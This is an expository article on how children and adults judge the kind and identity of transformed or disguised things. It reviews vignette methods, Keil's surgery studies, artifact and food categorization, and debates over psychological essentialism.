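# How people apply everyday concepts to transformed, copied and imaginary things

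## What do experimenters ask, and how should the answers be read?

Cognitive psychologists and experimental philosophers both study how people apply everyday concepts to unusual cases. They describe something that people seldom or never meet in ordinary life, such as an animal that turns into what looks like another species, a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemistry, a boat whose owner has replaced every plank, or a person whom a machine has copied. Then they ask people what it is, or whether it is still the thing it was. Psychologists use such cases because ordinary ones rarely show which features people rely on. An ordinary tiger has stripes, tiger insides and tiger parents, so when people agree that it is a tiger, researchers can't tell which of these they relied on. Philosophers have also long argued from imaginary cases, mostly using their own reactions. Over the past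 two decades, experimental philosophers have presented such cases to people with no training in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, they usually use questionnaires in which participants read a short story, called a vignette, and give a judgment about it.

This method is simple, but the answers are hard to interpret. A short English question can mean several things, and different sets of individual answers can produce the same average.

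### What the question is about

"Is it still a boat?" is a question about kind, and psychologists call the answer a category membership judgment. "Is it still the boat my grandfather built?" asks whether a particular individual has continued to exist through some change, which philosophers call persistence. The two answers can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) uses "child" as an example of a concept that something can stop falling under without ceasing to exist, as a girl does when she grows up. Many philosophers think that with other concepts, perhaps "statue", whatever stops falling under the concept no longer exists. An experimenter who has asked only about the kind therefore cannot assume she knows what people would say about the individual.

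Questions about individuals need a further precaution, because in everyday English "same" can mean either similar or one and the same thing, which philosophers call numerical identity. Two cups from one mould may be exactly alike, but they are still two cups. A pan that was cold this morning and is hot now has changed, but it is still one pan. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, give the example of a friend who comes back from a semester abroad and is "not the same person", meaning that the friend has changed. When a mother of twins tells you that the person you met on Wednesday is not the person you met on Tuesday, she means that you met two people.

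They also showed that the ambiguity affects data. Their participants read a story about a man whose character changes after a brain injury. On a seven-point scale, they rated whether they sided with someone who thinks he survived or with someone who thinks a different person now exists. The ratings depended on how his character changed in the version they read. But when the same participants counted the people in the story, 92 or 93 percent answered "one" in every version. Many of those who leaned towards "a different person" evidently did not mean that there were two people.

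A third distinction is between membership in a kind and typicality, which is how good an example of the kind a thing seems. Almost everyone says that robins and penguins are both birds, but most English speakers find the robin more typical. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, 42 adults judged 293 animals and artifacts (things that people make for a purpose). They gave more all-or-none ratings for membership than for typicality when judging animals, but not when judging artifacts. Both judgments could still rest on a single sense of how similar a thing is to the category, as Hampton (2007) argues in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*. Membership would reach its maximum once the similarity was high enough, while typicality kept rising, much as a teacher can use one exam mark to decide both whether a student passes and what grade they get.

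### Stories, scales and groups

Most of the vignettes are of two types. In a transformation case, something happens to the thing. For example, a carpenter turns a church pew into a bookcase, and people say what it is afterwards. In a discovery case, someone learns what an unchanged thing is, as when a jeweller tests a ring that the family always took for gold and finds that it is brass. Someone who says "it isn't a pew" probably means that it no longer is one, but someone who says "it isn't gold" means that it never was. Researchers use both types for artifacts and for natural kinds, such as tigers, gold and water, which people take to exist in nature independently of anyone's purposes.

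The simplest way to collect answers is forced choice, in which participants must pick one of two options. The answers are easy to count, but participants can't express doubt. A rating scale lets them do so, but the ratings can be ambiguous. If somebody circles 7 on a ten-point scale from "squirrel" to "rabbit", she may think that the animal is mostly but not wholly a rabbit, or she may be fairly confident that it is wholly one. In one experiment in *Metamorphosis*, Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) dealt with this by asking for a two-way choice and then a separate confidence rating. They also worried about phrasing, because "Is it more likely to be a squirrel or a rabbit?" presupposes that the animal is definitely one or the other, while "Is it more of a squirrel or a rabbit?" allows for something in between.

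If each participant answers every version of a question, the researcher can compare the same person's answers and notice, for example, that someone finds an animal more typical of insects but still thinks it is a bird. However, Hampton and colleagues point out that someone who sees a typicality question and a membership question side by side, page after page, may feel that it would be uncooperative to keep giving identical answers, and so may exaggerate the difference. Giving each version to a separate group removes that pressure, but the researcher then cannot see how the two judgments relate within one person.

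### Four ways to get an average in the middle

Suppose that 70 people read about a wooden ladder whose owner has screwed it sideways to a wall and filled it with books. They rate the statement "this is a ladder" from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). The table shows how many people chose each rating in four imaginary surveys.

| Invented survey | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
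| Most people choose the middle | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Two confident camps | 30 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Random answers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| People accept both answers | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

A researcher who published only the average would report the same result four times. A reader might take that result to mean that people regard the thing as half a ladder, though nobody in the survey with two camps thinks so.

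The easiest remedy is to report the full distribution of ratings, but even the standard deviation, a measure of spread, helps. It is about 0.5 when ratings cluster in the middle, 2.0 when people answer at random and 2.9 when they split into two opposing groups. Averages can mislead in real data too. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, replotted answers to an earlier version of the brain-injury story. In one condition, the average agreement that the man was no longer the same person was 3.3, not far from the midpoint, yet a substantial share of participants strongly disagreed.

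The distribution of answers is less useful for telling opposed camps from noise, since answers in a small random sample can cluster by chance. Asking each person about several similar cases helps. Someone with a settled view about converted furniture will give much the same verdict on the ladder, the pew and a door that has become a table. Someone who answers at random will not, and will probably also deny that an ordinary ladder is a ladder. Hampton and colleagues used consistency across stories to show that a middling average in their mutation experiment came largely from opposed camps. Confidence ratings also help, because members of a camp should be sure of their answers, while people who choose the middle because they have no idea should not.

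None of this separates the top row of the table from the bottom one. The ratings are identical, because a person who thinks that the object is in one way plainly a ladder and in another way plainly not has no good place on the scale and may settle for the centre. Psychologists who study attitudes have the same difficulty with people who both like and dislike something. Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, explain the standard solution, which is to replace the single scale by two, one for each side. If P is the strength of the positive reaction and N that of the negative one, a common index of ambivalence is

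(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The index is high only when both reactions are strong and about equal. For the ladder, P is a person's answer to "in a way it is a ladder" and N is their answer to "in a way it is not". A person who answers 6 to both scores 6. A person who feels little pull either way and answers 2 to both scores 2, and a person who is confident that it is a ladder and answers 7 and 1 scores −2.

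Psychologists had long used certain photographs as emotionally neutral because people rated them near the middle of a scale from bad to good. Schneider and Schwarz report that when people used separate scales, they gave the same photographs both positive and negative ratings. This evidence concerns liking, and judgments about ladders may differ, but in both cases a single scale can't distinguish a mixed response from a neutral one. Adding "both" to the list of answers is a cruder remedy, and some people may choose it to avoid thinking. Whether individual readers feel drawn to two answers later became a central issue in a large study of a rebuilt rowboat.

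### Disagreement, ambivalence, uncertainty and indeterminacy

A case may produce no clear verdict for at least four reasons. First, people may disagree, as when Ann is sure that the object on the wall is a ladder and Ben is sure that it is not. Second, one person may be ambivalent, inclined to give both answers although they appear to conflict. Third, people may be uncertain about the facts. The story leaves out whether the owner sawed through the rails, and someone who cares about that will hesitate until she finds out. Fourth, the concept may be indeterminate, so that even if everyone knew every fact about the object, the meaning of "ladder" would not settle whether it is one.

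Ambivalence and uncertainty are easy to confuse because both make people slow and hesitant. But Schwarz and Schneider stress that an ambivalent person can be very confident in each of her two reactions, and more information may not help her.

Knobe thinks that ambivalence accounts for much of what looks like disagreement about philosophical cases. In one of his examples, a town forbids making music at home after midnight if neighbours live close by. A woman comes home late and sings to herself, almost inaudibly. She has broken the letter of the rule but not defeated its purpose, and people disagree about whether someone in such a case has violated the rule. In a study that Knobe reanalysed, each participant judged four cases of this sort, and most followed the letter in some and the purpose in others, so the disagreement is not simply between people who read rules literally and people who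 don't. This is still only indirect evidence of ambivalence because, as Knobe concedes, a person might have a 65 percent chance of reacting literally to any given case and never feel drawn to both answers at once.

Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen have since tested for this conflict directly. The abstract of their work appears in an announcement by Bauer (2026), in *Talk*. In fifteen thought experiments, they asked people whether they felt torn. In a second study they tracked people's mouse movements, assuming that a hand moving towards one answer will bend towards the other if that answer also attracts the person. They found conflict with both methods, and people felt it more when the answer they had rejected was popular. This is evidence of ambivalence in those fifteen cases. Knobe restricts his hypothesis to questions that philosophers have long debated, and it may not extend to every odd object.

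Experimenters can partly distinguish uncertainty about facts from trouble with a concept by asking the same question twice. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had Princeton undergraduates sort items into categories in two sessions. On borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, the students disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers, although they presumably knew what bookends are. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) compared such questions with questions of fact. Thirty-two students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half could answer only true or false, and the other half could also say they were not sure.

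For general knowledge, the "not sure" option made definite answers more consistent (90 percent against 82), and people who were unsure the first time were unsure again about 80 percent of the time. For category statements, the option made no difference (81 percent against 82), and people repeated "not sure" only about half the time. People usually know when they don't know a fact, but when a case is at the edge of a concept, they may feel certain one week and doubtful the next. However, statements about the students' own lives, which are matters of fact, followed the same pattern as the category statements, so the test does not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

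Indeterminacy is the hardest of the four to establish with a survey, because it is a property of a concept or a word, and a survey collects only what people say. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of a man 180 centimetres tall. Even if everyone knows his exact height, there is no absolute answer to whether he should be called tall. One view is that the meaning of "tall" leaves the cut-off open. Another, which many find hard to believe, is that there is an exact cut-off but nobody can know where it is. A few philosophers think the world itself is vague. Supporters of all three views can expect people to waver and disagree around 180 centimetres, so finding this in a survey doesn't support one view over the others.

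Disagreement does not prove that a concept is indeterminate. A school class may split evenly over whether 91 is prime, even though the definition settles that it isn't (91 is 7 times 13). Agreement is also weak evidence that a concept is determinate. In an experiment that Knobe describes, researchers offered people money if their reading of a rule matched another participant's, and the answers shifted towards the letter of the rule. The participants had learned nothing new about the rule, but the money gave them a reason to guess what someone else would say.

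## Why does a disguised raccoon stay a raccoon when a coffeepot can become a bird feeder?

The developmental psychologist Frank Keil ran the best-known transformation experiments and described them in his 1989 book *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development*. He told children stories in which doctors make one thing look like another. Older children said an animal stayed what it had been, while children of all ages accepted that an artifact had become something else.

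### The surgery stories

In JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching demonstration of Keil's method, a child hears a story in which doctors shave off part of a raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sack of smelly stuff into its body. The child sees pictures of the animal before and after the operation and says whether it is now a skunk or a raccoon. In another story, the doctors saw the handle, spout and base off a coffeepot, seal the openings, cut a window in the side, attach a little stick and fill the pot with bird food. The child says whether it is a coffeepot or a bird feeder.

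The interviewer then asks for reasons and raises objections. A child who says "raccoon" may have to explain how the animal can be one when it looks and smells like a skunk. Coders read the whole conversation and score it from 1 to 3. A 1 means the child thinks the thing has changed kind. A 2 means the child can't decide, like the one in the demonstration who suggests "a rac-unk or a skoon". A 3 means the child insists that the thing hasn't changed kind.

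The averages below are approximate, because Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated them from Keil's graphs.

| Keil's age groups | Average age | Living things | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

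By fourth grade, children almost always said the animal was still its original kind. The kindergartners' 1.75 could mean either that they disagreed with one another or that many of them were undecided. Keil mentions that several kindergartners decided the animal had changed but were troubled that it had babies of its old kind. He concluded that as children grow up, they rely less on characteristic appearance and more on an understanding of biology.

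According to Asplin, when Keil's story was only about an animal in a costume, three-year-olds said it was still the same kind of animal, but two-year-olds did not. So a five-year-old may well know that appearances can mislead and still think that surgery changes a raccoon enough to make it a skunk.

The comparison between animals and artifacts is not entirely fair. The doctors leave the raccoon's heart, bones and parentage alone, but they cut a hole in the coffeepot, so it can no longer hold coffee. Part of the difference in the answers may come from how much the doctors changed. Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben gave a neater example in 1988, in which a banana and a boomerang are both straightened. People still regard the banana as a banana, but they see the boomerang as a stick. Even so, straightening presumably stops the boomerang from returning when thrown, whereas the banana is still as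 good to eat.

### The same stories with a stricter interview

Asplin repeated the experiment at the University of Massachusetts with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. She was worried about Keil's interviews because his interviewers knew what he expected to find, challenged the children's answers, and often told the children what parents and babies the animal had. Her interviewer did not know the hypothesis and kept to a script. She also added a question about what kind of babies the animal would have, or what would grow from the plant's seeds. The table gives the average final scores on Keil's scale for familiar living things (a horse, a raccoon, a tiger and a potato) and for artifacts.

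| Asplin's age groups | What is the living thing now? | What offspring will it have? | What is the artifact now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Ten-year-olds | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Adults | 1.78 | 2.27 | 1.00 |

Asplin found the same pattern as Keil: people only ever said that living things stayed what they were, and they said so more often with age. But her scores were far lower. Keil's fourth graders averaged about 2.8, while Asplin's ten-year-olds averaged 1.35. Even her adults averaged less than 2, so they said "skunk" or "zebra" more often than "raccoon" or "horse".

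Asplin offers two explanations. Keil's persistent interviewers may have made children think harder, or they may have led the children to the expected answer by making them feel that their first one was wrong. Her groups were small, and her results don't show which explanation is right. But they do show that "people think a disguised raccoon is still a raccoon" is too strong, because many adults will call it a skunk when they are looking at a picture of a skunk and nobody presses them.

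Some people who say the animal has changed kind are probably just describing how it looks. One adult called an altered tarsier (a small primate) a koala, but when asked why, said that it looked like a koala and was probably still the first animal. Eight participants, four of them adults, consistently answered that the living thing was now of the new kind but that its offspring would be of the old kind. This pair of answers makes more sense if "skunk" described the animal's appearance, and they thought about biology only when asked about offspring, than if "skunk" was a considered biological judgment. The reasons people gave fit this interpretation. Those who said that the animal had changed mostly pointed to how it looked, while those who gave biological reasons, which seven-year-olds hardly ever did, said that it hadn't.

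Asplin also included living things that her participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a South American bird that climbs trees with its wings. In the story, surgeons make it look like a goose. People treated these cases much like the familiar ones, both when they said what the thing was and when they predicted its offspring. They must have applied something more general than facts about hoatzins, such as the rule that animals have young of their own kind.

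### When the insides don't match the outside

In Keil's discovery experiments, children heard about an unaltered animal that looked and behaved like a horse, then learned that it had the insides of a cow and that its parents were cows. Younger children again tended to go by appearance and call it a horse, while older children and adults tended to call it a cow. Learning about an artifact's insides or origin made no comparable difference to what people called it.

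Children gave the deeper answer later in the discovery stories than in the surgery stories, and less confidently. This is odd if they think an animal's insides determine its kind, because an animal with cow insides should then be easy to classify. But children hear at the start of the surgery story that the animal is a raccoon, so a child who believes that animals don't change kind can keep that answer. In the discovery story, nobody tells them that the animal is a cow, and they have to work it out from its insides and parents. A child could therefore do well on the surgery stories without any opinion about what makes a raccoon a raccoon. The dispute about hidden essences depends partly on results like this.

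Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman thought that Keil's task hid what young children know. It makes children choose between two kinds when the pictures favour the wrong one, and it never changes the insides while leaving the outside alone. In a study from *Insides and essences* (Gelman and Wellman, 1991), 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds imagined removing the insides or outsides of things. For a dog, the experimenter asked what would happen if you removed the blood and bones and left only the outside, or removed the fur and left only the inside. As a check, she also asked about a dog that just stands up. Each time, the children said whether it was still a dog and whether it could still bark and eat dog food.

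Children were asked about seven things whose insides matter, including a turtle, an egg and a car. They said that removing the insides changed what the thing was in 72 percent of answers, compared with 35 percent for removing the outside and 12 percent for just moving it. They said the thing could no longer do what it normally does in 92 percent of answers about removing the insides and 29 percent of answers about removing the outside. For containers such as jars, whose contents don't make them what they are, children said that removing the contents changed what the thing was in only 17 percent of answers.

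So four- and five-year-olds do not go by looks alone. But Gelman and Wellman deliberately removed only the thinnest outer layer, such as fur, paint or peel, and a dog loses much less without its fur than without its blood and bones. The children may have been responding to how much was missing, or to the fact that what remained no longer worked. They also treated insides as important for artifacts, judging that a book without pages was no longer a book and a car without a motor was no longer a car. The experiment is therefore good evidence that young children treat insides as important, but weaker evidence that they think about animals and artifacts differently.

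Adults distinguish natural kinds from artifacts more clearly when they consider chromosomes. In two experiments from 1989, adults considered physical characteristics, function, and chromosomes or molecular structure. In the first, they decided whether something would still belong to its kind if it differed in one of these respects. In the second, they judged things that matched the kind in only one of these respects, such as a creature with a horse's chromosomes that neither looked nor functioned like a horse. In both experiments, chromosomes and molecular structure mattered more for natural kinds than for artifacts, while function mattered more for artifacts.

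The results compare how much a feature counts in classifying animals with how much it counts in classifying artifacts, so they don't show that chromosomes define animal kinds or that functions define artifact kinds. Chromosomes could count for more in horses than in chairs even if a horse's looks also counted for a great deal.

### What makes an artifact the kind of thing it is?

The children's answers about Keil's coffeepot don't show whether people classify artifacts by form, use or the maker's intention, because all three changed at once. The doctors gave the pot a new shape and a new use, and they meant it to be a bird feeder.

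Function helps distinguish everyday artifacts, since a chair is for sitting on and an umbrella keeps off the rain, but it doesn't fully determine how people categorize them. In *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) found that people refused to count some objects that had the usual function of the category and counted others that didn't. In experiments they published in 1992, form mattered more than function. People accepted an object as a member of the category 58 percent of the time when it looked normal but had an unusual function, and only 25 percent of the time when it had the normal function but looked unusual. A stool shows why form might matter, since it is for sitting on, like a chair, but has no back.

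Another view is that an object's kind depends on what its maker intended it to be. This would explain why a broken chair is still a chair even though nobody can sit on it. Lance Rips tested the idea in 1989 with an object that looked like an umbrella but was designed as a lampshade. People judged it more similar to an umbrella but more likely to be a lampshade. Their judgments of kind did not simply follow similarity, and he found much the same with his better-known stories about mutated animals.

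Children seem to learn gradually to judge what an object is by what its maker intended. *To Be or Not to Be*, by Girgis, Nguyen and colleagues, describes earlier research in which six- and seven-year-olds said that an envelope cut into pieces was still an envelope because someone had made it to be one, while four- and five-year-olds said it wasn't because you could no longer use it.

Later experiments make Rips's result look less general. Sergio Chaigneau, Lawrence Barsalou and Steven Sloman (2004) wrote scenarios about objects such as a mop and changed one feature at a time. Changing what the object currently did always affected its name more than changing what its maker had intended. The two findings may be compatible, because Rips's object was new. When nobody has used a thing yet, the designer's plan is the best clue to what it will be used for. When a mop has already been used, people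 can also consider how it was used.

Real objects can have complicated histories too. A tower in the port of Collioure, in southwest France, served as a lighthouse from the Middle Ages. It became the bell tower of a chapel in the eighteenth century, and in the nineteenth it got a Tuscan-style cupola, which made it look more like a bell tower. Its original purpose supports calling it a lighthouse, while its present use and its form since the cupola was added support calling it a bell tower.

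Psychologists have built similar imaginary cases using all eight possible combinations of original purpose, present use and appearance. Present use had the largest effect on what people called the object. The effects added together, so using a building as an art gallery would make people more willing to call it one by about the same amount whatever it looked like and whatever its builders had planned.

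When people judged plants and animals with similar combinations of appearance and behaviour, inner biology, and offspring, all three had strong effects of about the same size. This is further evidence that adults do not ignore an animal's looks. Unlike with artifacts, though, the effect of one feature depended on the others. The proportions of people accepting each of two rival names for an artifact tended to add up to more than 100 percent, as if one building could be both a church and an art gallery. They tended to add up to less than 100 percent for living things, so a creature with some features of a crab and some of a lobster might count as neither.

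A person can call the coffeepot a bird feeder without denying that it is in some sense still a coffeepot, but children couldn't say so when answering Keil's two-choice question. People seem to feel that the animal, however, can't be both a raccoon and a skunk.

### Foods that don't fit the contrast

Food is hard to classify as simply a natural kind or an artifact. Apples grow on trees, but growers plant the trees for a purpose. Although people design bread, they don't usually think of it as a tool. Girgis and colleagues compared foods with other things in two studies, published online in the *Journal of Cognition and Development* in December 2025. The 189 participants across both studies were four- and five-year-olds, six- and seven-year-olds, and young adults, all from the northeastern United States.

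In the first study, 97 people saw pictures of an apple, broccoli, bread, chocolate, a branch, a cactus, a ball and a pencil. A woman cut each thing with a knife or crushed it with a hammer, and the researcher asked, for example, whether it was an apple or not an apple. Adults were most likely to say that the foods were still the same kind of thing, less likely to say so of the branch and the cactus, and least likely to say so of the ball and the pencil. Six- and seven-year-olds also said so most often of the foods, but did not distinguish the branch and the cactus from the ball and the pencil. The youngest children made no clear distinction among any of them.

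The second study had 92 new participants, who heard descriptions but saw no pictures. The researchers doubled the list to 16 things, adding cheese, shrimp, a worm and a clock, among others, and asked about removing the insides, crushing and melting. This time, adults were most likely to say that processed foods remained the same kind of thing, followed by natural foods, other natural things and then artifacts. When the insides had been removed, adults said this of processed foods 79 percent of the time and of natural foods 66 percent. The figures for six- and seven-year-olds were lower, at 43 and 27 percent, but in the same order. Even the youngest children now said this more often of foods than of other things.

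People did not judge that worms and cacti kept their identity better than bread and chocolate, so being natural isn't what makes a thing's kind hard to destroy. The researchers doubt that people judge processed foods by function, as they might other artifacts, and accept crushed bread as bread because it can still be eaten. A crushed apple is edible too, yet the older groups were less willing to accept crushed natural foods than crushed processed ones. Fewer than a fifth of the explanations that adults and older children gave for foods mentioned eating. The researchers conclude that people treat food as a separate domain and consider its origin, its insides and how much people have done to it.

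A simpler explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that several of the processed foods are substances. Chocolate is the same stuff all the way through, so a crumb of it is still chocolate, whereas a piece of a ball is not a ball. English grammar reinforces this difference, because we say "some chocolate" but "a ball". This would explain the results for bread, cheese and chocolate without assuming that people think about food in a special way. It does less to explain why adults in the first study preferred apples and broccoli to branches and cacti. However, about a third of the adults in that study said that everything was still what it had been, and the study included no question with a clearly correct answer to check whether they were paying attention.

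The people in these studies lived in two American communities, and the researchers expect that different food habits elsewhere could change the results. They are more confident that the results for natural kinds in general would hold across cultures, citing earlier work in which children from different cultures classified in similar ways from about age four.

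## Do people believe that things have hidden essences?

Many psychologists think that when a surgeon disguises a raccoon by dyeing its fur, people still call it a raccoon because they believe that something hidden makes it one and that the dye doesn't change this hidden thing. These psychologists call the hidden thing an essence, and they call the hypothesis that people believe in essences psychological essentialism. In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) argued against the common assumption that a concept is just a cluster of easily noticed features. They proposed that people also assume that deeper features produce the noticeable ones.

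### What someone who believes in essences believes

Someone who thinks that tigers have an essence probably also believes that a cub gets it from its parents and keeps it for life, that all tigers and only tigers have it, and that it gives them their stripes. She would also expect what she learns about one tiger to be true of others. Susan Gelman's 2003 book lists six components of this kind of belief: categories support inferences, have non-obvious properties, survive transformations, have sharp boundaries, are innate and have causal power.

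*Childhood Essentialism* (Gelman, 2025) describes how psychologists test whether children believe in hidden essences. To study inference, they teach a child one fact about a flamingo, which they call a bird, and a different fact about a bat. Then they show the child a blackbird that looks like the bat and ask which fact is true of it. By age four or five, children usually choose the fact about the flamingo. To study category boundaries, they tell children that a character from far away and all his friends think a cat and a dog are the same kind of animal. Children usually say that he is wrong.

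To study beliefs about inheritance, psychologists tell stories about babies that grow up with the wrong family. Gelman reports in *Psychological essentialism in children* that preschool children typically say a kangaroo raised by goats will have a pouch and be good at hopping, even though it never sees another kangaroo. Five-year-olds also predict that a child switched at birth will speak the language of its birth parents, which is false, so they can't have learned it from experience.

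Each of these answers has other possible explanations, so the case for essentialism depends on how well they fit together, and they do so only loosely. Gelman points out that people treat gold as having an essence although gold isn't born, and that they do the same with "adolescent" although everyone grows out of it. Six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a characteristic is inborn don't conclude that it can't change. Researchers also haven't agreed on the components of essentialism, and the lists Gelman collects have between four and eleven entries. Someone who expresses one of these beliefs may therefore not hold the others.

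### An essence that nobody has to know

Four-year-olds know nothing about DNA, and most adults couldn't say how a raccoon's DNA differs from a skunk's. Medin and Ortony proposed that people can believe in essences without such knowledge, because the essence can be a placeholder. A person can be sure that something makes tigers tigers without knowing what it is, much as a driver can be sure that a rattle in the engine has a cause. According to Rakoczy and Cacchione (2017), if you ask people what the essence of a tiger is, they mostly answer that zoologists know or that researchers will find out.

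In one experiment that Gelman describes, five-year-olds and college students saw pictures of two animals that looked nearly identical and heard that one was a dog and the other a wolf. Both groups said that checking the animals' insides or parentage would help to tell which was which. Few of them could have said how a wolf's insides differ from a dog's, but they expected a difference.

A placeholder often can't settle an odd case because it contains so little. Gelman says it would typically not be enough to determine which things a word applies to. Scientists might, for example, replace the DNA in a fertilised horse egg with a cow's, and the animal might grow up looking like a cow. Someone who believes that horses inherit an essence from their parents, and that this essence makes them look like horses, would then have a reason to say "horse" and a reason to say "cow", and her belief would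 give her no way to rank the two. Keil's discovery stories avoided this difficulty because his horse-like animal had a cow's insides and cows for parents.

All this evidence is about what people believe, and they may be wrong. Even if every participant said the raccoon was still a raccoon because of its essence, that would be no evidence that raccoons have one. Gelman calls essentialism a cognitive bias. Biologists have not found an inner property that is identical in all members of a species and absent from every other animal. They distinguish species at the level of interbreeding populations, which evolve. People also believe in essences that clearly don't exist. Most Americans in one survey agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races, which is false.

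### Causes without an essence

Other theories explain many of the same answers without a hidden property that defines the kind. They differ most clearly from essentialism, and from one another, over things whose insides and appearance don't match. The table shows what each theory predicts when people hear about an animal that looks and behaves like a spider but has the insides of a bee.

| Theory | What people believe about bees | What they should call the animal |
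|---|---|---|
| Psychological essentialism | One hidden property makes them bees and causes their features | A bee, if they think the property is in its insides |
| Minimal account | Something about being a bee causes their features | A bee, if they know that it came to look like a spider in an unnatural way |
| Causal homeostasis | Many features cause and support one another | Less clearly a bee, the more of these features have changed |
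| Teleological essentialism | Their purpose makes them bees | A spider, if it now does what spiders are for |

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed the minimal account in *The essentialist aspect of naive theories* (2000). He argued that essentialism explains children's inferences only because it includes the claim that they believe in causal laws, so psychologists can explain the inferences without assuming that children also believe in essences. A child who believes that something about being a tiger causes stripes can infer that the next tiger will have stripes, even if she has no opinion about what that something is or whether it is the same in every tiger.

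Strevens's account also explains how children judge Keil's disguised animals. On this account, children usually infer an animal's kind from its looks, but they stop doing so when they know that the looks came from a costume or bleach rather than developing naturally.

In *Why essences are essential in the psychology of concepts* (2001), Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, including Gelman and Medin, replied in defence of essentialism that children do have opinions about what the "something" is. When four-year-olds heard that someone had taken a seed out of an apple and planted it in a pot with flowers, they typically predicted that an apple tree would grow, although nobody had called it an apple seed. This is not a strong objection, because a child can easily guess that a seed from an apple is an apple seed and then apply one of Strevens's laws.

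Their point about dodos is harder to answer. Dodos were slow, naive and tasty, so hunters killed them all. Something about being a dodo therefore caused them to be killed by hunters, yet nobody thinks of this as part of what dodos are like, the way stripes are part of what tigers are like. Strevens needs to explain how people tell these two sorts of causal connection apart, but he wrote that the question was too big for his paper. Ahn and colleagues' explanation is that people already believe an animal's nature is biological, which Ahn and colleagues count as believing in an essence. But they add that the essence need not define the kind or have any particular location, which makes it close to Strevens's "something".

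Researchers still disagree about whether people think that a single thing causes all the typical features of a kind. Strevens's account allows one cause for a tiger's stripes and an unrelated one for its fierceness. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer a common cause. In one study, Lee Brooks and Timothy Wood had people learn categories whose members resembled one another but had no feature that all of them shared. Afterwards, almost everyone said that a single feature must have defined each category.

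Supporters of causal homeostasis agree with essentialists that people care about causes, but deny that a single cause has to determine what kind of thing something is. The idea comes from philosophers of science such as Richard Boyd, who argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that causal processes keep together. In everyday thinking, someone might similarly see a bird's light bones as helping it to fly, its flying as helping it to find food, and the food as keeping its feathers in good condition. If one of these features is missing, the others still give the person reason to call the creature a bird. If most are missing, the person should become unsure, or call it something in between. An essentialist instead expects people to look for the one property that determines whether it is a bird.

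An experiment in Bob Rehder's dissertation, *The Essence of Categories* (1998), makes it harder to infer a belief in essences from how people classify. When one attribute of a category caused most of the others, people classified as essentialists expect. But they also did so when one attribute was instead the effect of most of the others. People may give extra weight to whatever has the most causal connections, and an essence is only one example of this. The next section describes the most direct test between essence and homeostasis, which uses mutated animals.

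### Asking people directly

In the experiments so far, psychologists inferred a belief in essences from people's answers to other questions. In 2013, Ahn, Taylor and colleagues asked people directly whether they believed in essences, in *Causal essentialism in kinds*. They invented eight categories of living things, artifacts, medical disorders and mental disorders, each with three typical features. An "egoogle", for example, eats weeds, smells bad and has no natural predators.

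Each category had two versions. In one, participants read that there is a kind of animal called an egoogle. In the other, they read that a high school student had searched for animals on Google and called the ones on even-numbered results pages "egoogles". Both versions gave egoogles the same features, but only the first presented them as a real kind.

In the first experiment, 31 Yale students rated how strongly they agreed that something "shared by all and only" the members of a category caused their other features, even if no one knew what it was. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 8 (strongly agree), the average was 5.77 for kinds and 3.65 for arbitrary categories. The average for kinds was above the midpoint of 4.5 in all four domains, including artifacts.

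In another experiment, 96 people read about how the features were connected in a single member. For example, they might read that eating weeds made one egoogle smell bad, and that the smell kept predators away. They then rated how likely the same was to be true of other egoogles, on a nine-point scale. The average was 8.07 when egoogles were a kind and 6.35 when they were an arbitrary group. When people read that the one member's features were unrelated, they also generalised this more readily to others of a kind (6.48) than to others in an arbitrary group (5.21).

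The arbitrary versions may have lowered the ratings by giving people another explanation of what the members had in common, the student's search. So Ahn and colleagues ran another experiment with 20 people and no such story. Participants read about sets of three psychological symptoms and rated, from 1 to 9, how likely it was that the symptoms had a single cause. The average rating was 4.98 when the symptoms belonged to a named mental disorder and 3.83 when some people just happened to have all three. The difference again favours essentialism, but 4.98 is almost exactly the midpoint of the scale, so on average these participants did not think an essence likely even for the named disorder.

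Ahn and colleagues conclude that people openly endorse essences and that Strevens was wrong to do without them. But participants who agree that a kind has an essence may not have believed it before they were asked. Strevens himself suggested that anyone who starts to wonder what the "something" behind a tiger's stripes is may well conclude that it is a hidden property unique to tigers, and Ahn and colleagues' question invites people to wonder about exactly that. Another reason for caution is that people can believe that a kind has an essence and still classify things by other means. People agreed that a kind of artifact has an essence, yet Keil's participants readily let a coffeepot become a bird feeder. Brooks and Wood's participants, too, said that a defining feature existed when they could not have been using one.

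### Could the essence be a purpose?

Most essentialists assume that people who fill in the placeholder do so with something scientific, such as DNA. Rose and Nichols (2019), in *Teleological Essentialism*, think that people fill it with a purpose, or telos, as Aristotle did. They first asked people what the true purpose of bees and spiders is. For bees, 82 percent mentioned making honey or pollinating flowers. For spiders, 77 percent mentioned spinning webs or catching and eating insects.

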